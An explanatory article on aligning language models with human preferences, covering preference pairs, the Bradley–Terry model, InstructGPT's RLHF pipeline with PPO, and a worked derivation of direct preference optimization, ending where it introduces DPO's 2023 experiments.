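# RLHF, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning: three ways to align language models with human preferences

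## Weights, probabilities and preference data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion such pieces, according to the mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but its answers often aren't what the user wants. Developers therefore train it further. When they do this to bring its answers closer to what people want, they call it aligning the model with human preferences.

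Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model on people's judgments of answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of judgments without a second model. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), a service that OpenAI is closing as of December 2026, uses scores from a grader, which is a rule or program that the customer specifies. All three methods make answers that are judged better more likely by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds.

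### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. For example, "learning" could be a single token, or "learn" followed by "-ing". Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a model seen this way is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

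The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces it with probability 0.18. For an answer of several hundred tokens the product becomes absurdly small, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

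Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of m tokens, and π is the model. The three-token answer has a log-probability of −0.693 − 0.916 − 0.105, or about −1.71. Values closer to zero mean more likely answers. Long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones because each extra token adds a negative term. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), which proposes preference training in a single stage, uses this average.

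### One step of training

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example. If the developer wants a particular answer, the simplest loss is minus the log-probability of that answer. The software computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

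θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

In this formula, θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size, a small number that the developer picks. The software repeats this update on one batch of examples after another. Most practitioners use the AdamW optimizer, which also rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training could directly adjust the three raw scores from which the model computes those probabilities, one step of size 1 towards B would change the probabilities to roughly 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. Real training steps are far smaller. They also change weights that are shared across all prompts, so a step on one answer shifts the probabilities of many others.

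To take a gradient step, software needs the model's weights, the intermediate values computed between the prompt and the probabilities, and permission to write the new weights back. It needs the intermediate values because it calculates the gradient by working backwards through them. A person who only sends prompts to a company's model has none of these, and a prompt changes the model's input but leaves its weights unchanged. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the gradient steps on its own servers, using the customer's examples or scoring rules, and keeps the weights.

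### Copying good answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct use of the gradient step. The developer collects prompts with good answers, usually written by human experts but sometimes by a stronger model, and trains the model to make those answers more likely. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The answer used for training recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation and includes a draft reply.

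Demonstrations alone may not show which of several acceptable answers readers prefer. Suppose that half of the expert writers answer this question with a draft email and half with a list of tips, both acceptable. The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces each kind half of the time, as in the data. If nine in ten readers would prefer the draft, the demonstrations contain no record of that preference. The developer could remove the lists, but would first need someone to compare the two kinds of answer.

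Filtering also involves a tradeoff, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes: imitation can train on only the very best examples, leaving little data, or copy many examples of lower quality. In the paper's experiments, models trained on rankings did much better than those trained by imitation when answers varied by degrees of quality, but usually just slightly better when the data only distinguished good from bad.

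Hong and colleagues tested this more directly with OPT-350M, a small open model, and HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had compared pairs of assistant answers. They fine-tuned the model on only the winning answers and tracked the log-probabilities of both the winning and losing ones. Both rose together, and some losing answers became likelier than the winners. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which contains no direct penalty for an unwanted answer. At any single position, the other tokens do lose probability, as A and C did in the toy case. But two answers to a question about homework are both in English and about homework, so most of what makes the winner likelier also makes the loser likelier. This was a pilot study on one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones, but the loss lacks a direct penalty at every model size.

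### Preference pairs

The usual remedy is the preference pair, which is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. In the professor example, the rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the core intuition that such data works so well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

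"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the other one in its pair. Lambert points out that a pair can be useful even when both answers are correct or both are wrong. Some pairs do not need an annotator. He describes asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, and then asking again without that condition. Both poems are presentable, but only the first was written to meet the condition, so it becomes the chosen answer to the full prompt and the second becomes the rejected one.

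Human annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Training commonly discards that detail and keeps only which answer won, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Preference data is also expensive. Zeng and colleagues note that it typically costs less than demonstrations, but Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small.

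When the data include a rejected answer, training can lower probabilities as well as raise them. In the toy vocabulary, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one step of size 1 away from C changes them to about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. B loses probability even though nobody rejected it, and A, already the most likely, gains everything that B and C lose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the rejected option was less likely to begin with. DPO and some reinforcement learning methods lower probabilities in this way, so training on pairs can concentrate a model on what it already tended to write.

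### From comparisons to scores

A pair records an order, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The standard bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

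If answers A and B have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 0.73, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each answer's score with some random error and picks the one whose perceived score is higher. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the formula.

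Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training has to estimate them. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to the probability that the formula gave to the response the annotator rejected, so the less likely choice, B, changes them almost three times as much as A does (0.73 against 0.27). RLHF fits a separate reward model to produce the scores, while DPO computes them from the language model's own probabilities.

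The assumption that each answer has a single score can fail in a fairly ordinary situation, as an example from Zeng and colleagues shows. Three annotators rank answers X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z; another Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer X to Y, two out of three prefer Y to Z, and two out of three prefer Z to X. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference for each answer in every pair, despite the two-to-one majorities. Some methods avoid this by learning the preference probabilities directly, but their optimization problem is harder.

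Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) raise a different worry in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The model was developed around matches between players, who each meet many opponents, whereas preference datasets contain only sparse comparisons among a limited number of answers. Sun and colleagues ask what justifies treating the fitted numbers as rewards, though they grant that the practice is common and successful. A third difficulty, listed in *Lecture 8* of the course built around Lambert's book, is that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness at once. RLHF and DPO still use Bradley–Terry despite these problems, but a reward score is best read as an estimate of which answer a pool of annotators would pick rather than a direct measure of quality.

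### The reference model and fresh answers

Because the scores are estimates, developers are wary of letting a model chase them too far. Most training therefore involves a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually as SFT left it. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y; P is the model in training and Q is the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P gives more probability to answers that Q makes unlikely. For the toy step away from C it is about 0.05. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.07, so the divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order of the two distributions. Real models have too many possible answers to sum over, so the software estimates the divergence from samples. RLHF subtracts a multiple of it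 from the reward, while the DPO loss includes the reference model directly.

The methods also differ in where their training answers come from. In on-policy training, the current model writes new answers, and the next gradient step uses their scores. Offline training uses a fixed dataset. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for pairs whose answers came from the same family of models rather than from the latest version.

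Offline training is simpler and takes less compute because it generates no answers, but it gives the model no feedback on answers missing from the dataset. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible answers, one of which the reference model never gives. The data contains a single comparison, between the other two. Minimizing the DPO loss reduces the rejected answer's probability to zero, but any share of the freed probability can go to the answer that nobody has judged. On-policy training would eventually sample that answer and get a score for it, but this requires a judge to be available throughout training and to score far more answers than people could read.

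That judge can be a learned model or a program. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) uses this difference to distinguish preference tuning, which relies on a learned judge, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. OpenAI's graders can be programs of this sort, though a customer may also use a prompted model.

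| Method | Source of the signal | New answers sampled during training? | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human comparisons, by way of a reward model | Yes | The reward model, then the policy |
| DPO | Preference pairs, used directly | No, in the standard form | The policy |
| OpenAI's RFT (as of December 2026) | A grader that the developer specifies | Yes | The policy, on OpenAI's servers |

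## InstructGPT: reinforcement learning from human feedback

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI built by training GPT-3, its large 2020 model for continuing text, on people's judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training in enough detail to follow every stage. The models are now obsolete, but Zeng and colleagues still present the training method as the standard pipeline in late 2026.

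The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behavior they preferred. They fitted a reward function to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model and trained an agent to maximize it. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time taught it a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, training models to summarize and to continue a passage in a given style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then used it to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger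 that had only learned to imitate human summaries. InstructGPT extended the procedure from single tasks to almost anything that customers typed.

### Labelers and prompts

OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers checked how often each candidate's rankings and flags for sensitive text matched their own, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts.

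Most of the prompts came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing its models. OpenAI warned them there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal. Over 96% of the data was in English. Labelers had to write the prompts for the first InstructGPT model themselves, because users of ordinary GPT-3 rarely gave it instructions.

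| Stage | Training prompts from labelers | Training prompts from customers | What people added to each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first figure overstates the variety of the demonstrations because the researchers made several training examples from one labeler's instruction by combining it with different sample answers.

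In the supervised stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop training. But further passes improved the model's reward scores and human ratings, so the researchers chose their final supervised model by reward score. They started reinforcement learning with a model from a separate run, trained for two passes on the demonstrations with some of GPT-3's pre-training text mixed in.

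### From rankings to a reward model

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts in the second stage therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI discarded the ties. Ranking reduces the reading needed per comparison because a labeler reads each answer once and it then counts in several pairs.

The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights. A language model's last layer turns its internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number for the whole prompt and answer. They then trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking:

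loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log sigmoid( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Suppose a labeler has ranked four answers and the reward model scores them, from best to worst, 1.5, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4. The order is right, but the loss is still about 0.31. Most of it comes from pairs of neighbors in the ranking, whose scores are close together, and training would widen those gaps.

Each answer in a ranking appears in several pairs. The researchers at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so each answer contributed to as many as eight separate gradient steps, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same step, which was also much faster because the model had to process each answer only once.

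A reward model with 175 billion weights could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, so the researchers used the 6-billion-weight model for policies of every size. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so they could choose the zero point, and they set it so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A reward of 2.0 therefore means that labelers have a predicted chance of about 88% of preferring the answer to a demonstration that scores 0.

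### Reward minus distance

No human takes part in the third stage, in which training adjusts the policy to raise this quantity for its answers to customers' prompts:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model from the supervised stage. The log-ratio measures how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Its average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the reference model. The developer sets β, the size of the penalty per unit of divergence.

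An answer with a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5 is about 148 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, though in a 100-token answer this requires each token to be only about 5% more likely. At β = 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.1 and R is 1.9. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 1.0 and R is 1.0. A plainer answer with a reward of 1.5 that is equally likely under both models has no penalty, so its R is 1.5 at either setting. The first answer therefore has the higher R at β = 0.02, but the plainer one does at β = 0.2.

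According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward scores are more trustworthy. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, people's ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. In principle this objective has an exact solution, which DPO starts from, but RLHF approaches that solution by trial and error.

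### How PPO changes the policy

The algorithm that does this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced as a general method for reinforcement learning. In each round, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes, PPO runs the current policy to collect samples, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and then updates the weights.

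Each round of InstructGPT's training began with the current policy writing 512 answers to prompts from the third set. The reward model gave each finished answer one score. The reference model computed its own probability for every token of the answer, and the KL penalty applied to each token separately.

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which of several hundred tokens helped, or whether 1.9 is a good result for that prompt. PPO therefore trains a value model, which takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward that followed minus this prediction. If the value model predicts 1.2 at the start of an answer and the answer receives 1.9, the first token has an advantage of +0.7, and training makes it more likely. If the prediction were 2.5, the advantage would be −0.6, and training would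 make the token less likely. In practice, PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, which also includes the predictions at later tokens, so a token gets more of the credit if the predicted reward jumps after it.

The policy could now simply raise the probability of every token with a positive advantage. But the advantages describe answers from the policy as it was at the start of the round, and a large step would carry the policy to a place where they no longer apply. PPO limits the step by means of the probability ratio. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) writes the quantity that PPO maximizes, averaged over the sampled tokens, in this form:

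min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), where ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

A is the advantage, π_old is the policy that generated the answers, and π_new is the policy after the steps taken so far in the round. "Clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is +1. As training raises the probability, the objective grows until the token reaches 0.24, where ρ is 1.2. Beyond that, the clipped term stays at 1.2, so the minimum is constant and the token contributes no more gradient. If the advantage is −1, training lowers the probability, and the gradient becomes zero below 0.16. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If a token with an advantage of −1 has risen to 0.30, the unclipped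 term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. PPO uses the lower value, −1.5, which still changes with ρ, so the gradient can bring the probability back down.

The software split the 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and took one gradient step on each. Every ratio is exactly 1 during the first step because the policy hasn't changed yet, so clipping only has an effect in later steps. The software trained the value model alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of the value model's predictions. It then discarded the answers and used the updated policy to generate 512 new ones. The full run used 256,000 answers, or about 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps, and each prompt appeared about eight times.

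Clipping and the KL penalty limit different kinds of change in the policy. Clipping keeps the policy close to the version that generated the current batch. That version changes every round, so 500 small changes could still add up to a large one. The KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run.

### Four models at once

PPO in this form uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Training updates only the policy and the value model, but every round uses all four, and reloading models of this size from disk each time would be slow.

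OpenAI stored weights in a 16-bit format, or two bytes per weight. The largest policy had 175 billion weights, which took up 350 gigabytes, and its reference model took up another 350. The reward and value models, with 6 billion weights each, added only 24 gigabytes in total. If they had been as large as the policy, the four models would have needed 1.4 terabytes, not counting the more precise copies of the weights and the running averages that the optimizer keeps for the models being trained.

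A developer can use fewer models by having the value model share most of its weights with the policy, though Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because early updates to the value model could otherwise damage the policy. If a program scores the answers, the developer also doesn't need a reward model.

Fine-tuning InstructGPT took much less computation than pre-training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days and the supervised run took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for pre-training. A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. These figures exclude the labelers' time.

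### What the labelers preferred

The main test took its prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples of good behavior. Supervised fine-tuning improved GPT-3's answers more than prompting did, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

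The researchers checked several objections to this test. Customers had written the prompts with InstructGPT models in mind, which might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. Many of the judges had supplied training data and might have been rewarding their own taste, but a second group of labelers, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. To test whether any fine-tuning would have done as well, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections lean towards classification and short factual questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

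Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 because it followed their instructions more reliably, but this doesn't show that it was the more capable model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the small InstructGPT scored 55% without examples in the prompt, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information the user supplied, labelers found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The results section, which relies on human ratings, describes the improvements as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT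 model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. Two colleagues thanked in the acknowledgements had pointed out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, so the more cautious description seems more reliable.

The toxicity results depended on the instruction. The table below gives the largest models' average scores from an automatic toxicity rater, where lower scores mean less toxic output.

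| Instruction before the text | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was better at being either polite or offensive on request, as one would expect from training in which labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

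### The losses on standard benchmarks

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse than GPT-3 at some tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. The following scores are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
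| DROP, reasoning with figures in a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. At every step, the researchers added a second gradient, multiplied by 27.8, to the PPO gradient. This second gradient raised the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's pre-training data, so the model kept training on its original task. Labelers liked the resulting answers about as much as before, and the paper calls this version InstructGPT.

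The recovery was incomplete. Without examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for InstructGPT, and supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered it to 15.8. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β, a simpler remedy. In tests on the smallest model, even a value of 2.0, a hundred times the usual one, failed to restore the scores and greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect translation or reading comprehension. Pre-training text is much more varied, but the researchers concede that training on it can also bring back unwanted behavior that the text contains.

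### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues describe the result of RLHF as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves. This is more careful than the common claim that RLHF aligns a model with "human preferences".

The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35. The labelers followed OpenAI's written instructions, and the researchers settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the outcome by supplying most of the prompts. They weren't a cross-section of the public either, since for most of the project they came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

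Even in this selected group, two labelers made the same choice only about 73% of the time. That would be the agreement rate if the labelers split roughly 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, though some pairs were presumably easy and others close to a coin toss. To test how well reward models predicted the choices of new people, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The models therefore agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did.

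This is decent evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of individual labelers. The evidence is limited, though, because the new labelers came through the same vendors as the old ones. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeler, so the data usually can't show where people would have disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that following the average labeler may be wrong when people disagree, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority whose members would judge it differently.

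The developer's instructions to labelers can matter as much as who the labelers are. In the 2019 project on summaries, labelers rated the final model's output highly, but the researchers thought it was fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Those labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This made the data more consistent, but it did so by bringing the labelers closer to the researchers' view of a good summary.

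Instructions to labelers can affect a model's behavior more strongly than intended. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that this habit of hedging came partly from their telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned that preference.

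Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that labelers, researchers or customers are the right people to decide, and they think no single model can satisfy everyone's preferences. They suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but note that a group's model might still affect people outside it.

### Feedback from another model

A developer can also replace the labeler with a language model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes the prompt it used for this. The model reads a conversation and two possible replies, then must pick the one that better fits a stated principle, regardless of its other qualities, by answering only A or B. The output is an ordinary preference pair, so the reward model and PPO can use it without modification. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar substitution in evaluation, where either people or a specialized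 language model may decide which of two answers is better.

With AI feedback, a model can judge far more pairs than 40 contractors could, and can give a separate verdict on each principle instead of one overall ranking. But somebody still has to write the principles, and the model's interpretation of them depends on its training. If that training included human comparisons, the earlier labelers' preferences carry over into the new data, along with any habits, such as hedging, that the model learned from them.

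## Direct preference optimization: training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective as the last stage of InstructGPT's training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact solution to that objective to derive a loss for training the language model directly on preference pairs. Training needs only two models, the policy and the reference model, whereas PPO needs four.

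### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose for now that someone has told us the reward r of every possible answer to a prompt. Training should then find the policy π with the highest average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table below shows the calculation for a prompt with three possible answers at β = 1.

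| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Here Z is 2.79. The best policy still gives A and B together almost half of the probability, although C has the highest reward. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61, for a total of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from leaving the reference model unchanged. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, for a total of 1.03. With β = 10, the penalty dominates and the probabilities barely move, to 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With β = 0.1, C gets more than 99.99%.

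No policy achieves a higher value of the objective than π*. To prove this, we solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The policy in training, π, appears only in the divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The highest achievable value is therefore β log Z(x), or log 2.79 = 1.03 in the example. The formula is older than language models. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the theory of discrete choice, where it describes a decision maker who is penalized for departing from a default.

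Unfortunately, nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible answer.

### Cancelling the normalizing term

DPO avoids computing Z(x) by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2. So the optimal policy and the reference model together determine the reward up to a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

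The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant β log Z(x) cancels. The difference between C and B is 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1. The constant cancels only because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and used the standard loss for fitting a reward model. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the result is

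L_DPO = −log sigmoid( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. Training adjusts the language model's weights until its log-ratios predict the annotators' choices. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. It does the work of the reward model in RLHF.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't restrict the kinds of reward that training can learn, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one that takes the form of an implicit reward. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that Bradley–Terry can. It also has the same limits as that model, including its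 failure on circular preferences.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds for the optimal policy, but a training run may stop well short of it. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. PPO, by contrast, applies its KL penalty in every round of training.

### One pair, step by step

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, is also zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

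Now suppose that β = 0.1 and that training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss has fallen to 0.474. The chosen answer is about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely.

The developer chooses β, which determines how far the probabilities have to move. The policy needs a margin of 1 to predict that 73% of annotators prefer the chosen answer. That margin requires a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, but only 1 at β = 1. A low β therefore allows larger departures from the reference model, as in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

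The gradient shows which pairs have the most influence. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L_DPO = −β × sigmoid( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The sigmoid in front is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is the preferred one. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 in the example. It falls to 0.02 for a pair with a margin of 4 and rises to 0.98 for a margin of −4. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, and almost none to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

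This weighting is essential. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when". A log-probability can fall without limit, and the weight shrinks the updates from a pair once the model has learned it.

A mislabeled pair also gets a high weight, since a good policy will rank the two responses the other way. Even so, pairs with low margins seem useful for training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) computed margins with a model that had already gone through preference training, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. They report better results than with the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Their ranking puts negative margins first, so the selection presumably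 included some mislabeled pairs along with the hard ones.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their results explain why DPO spread so quickly, though later studies compared it with PPO more thoroughly.

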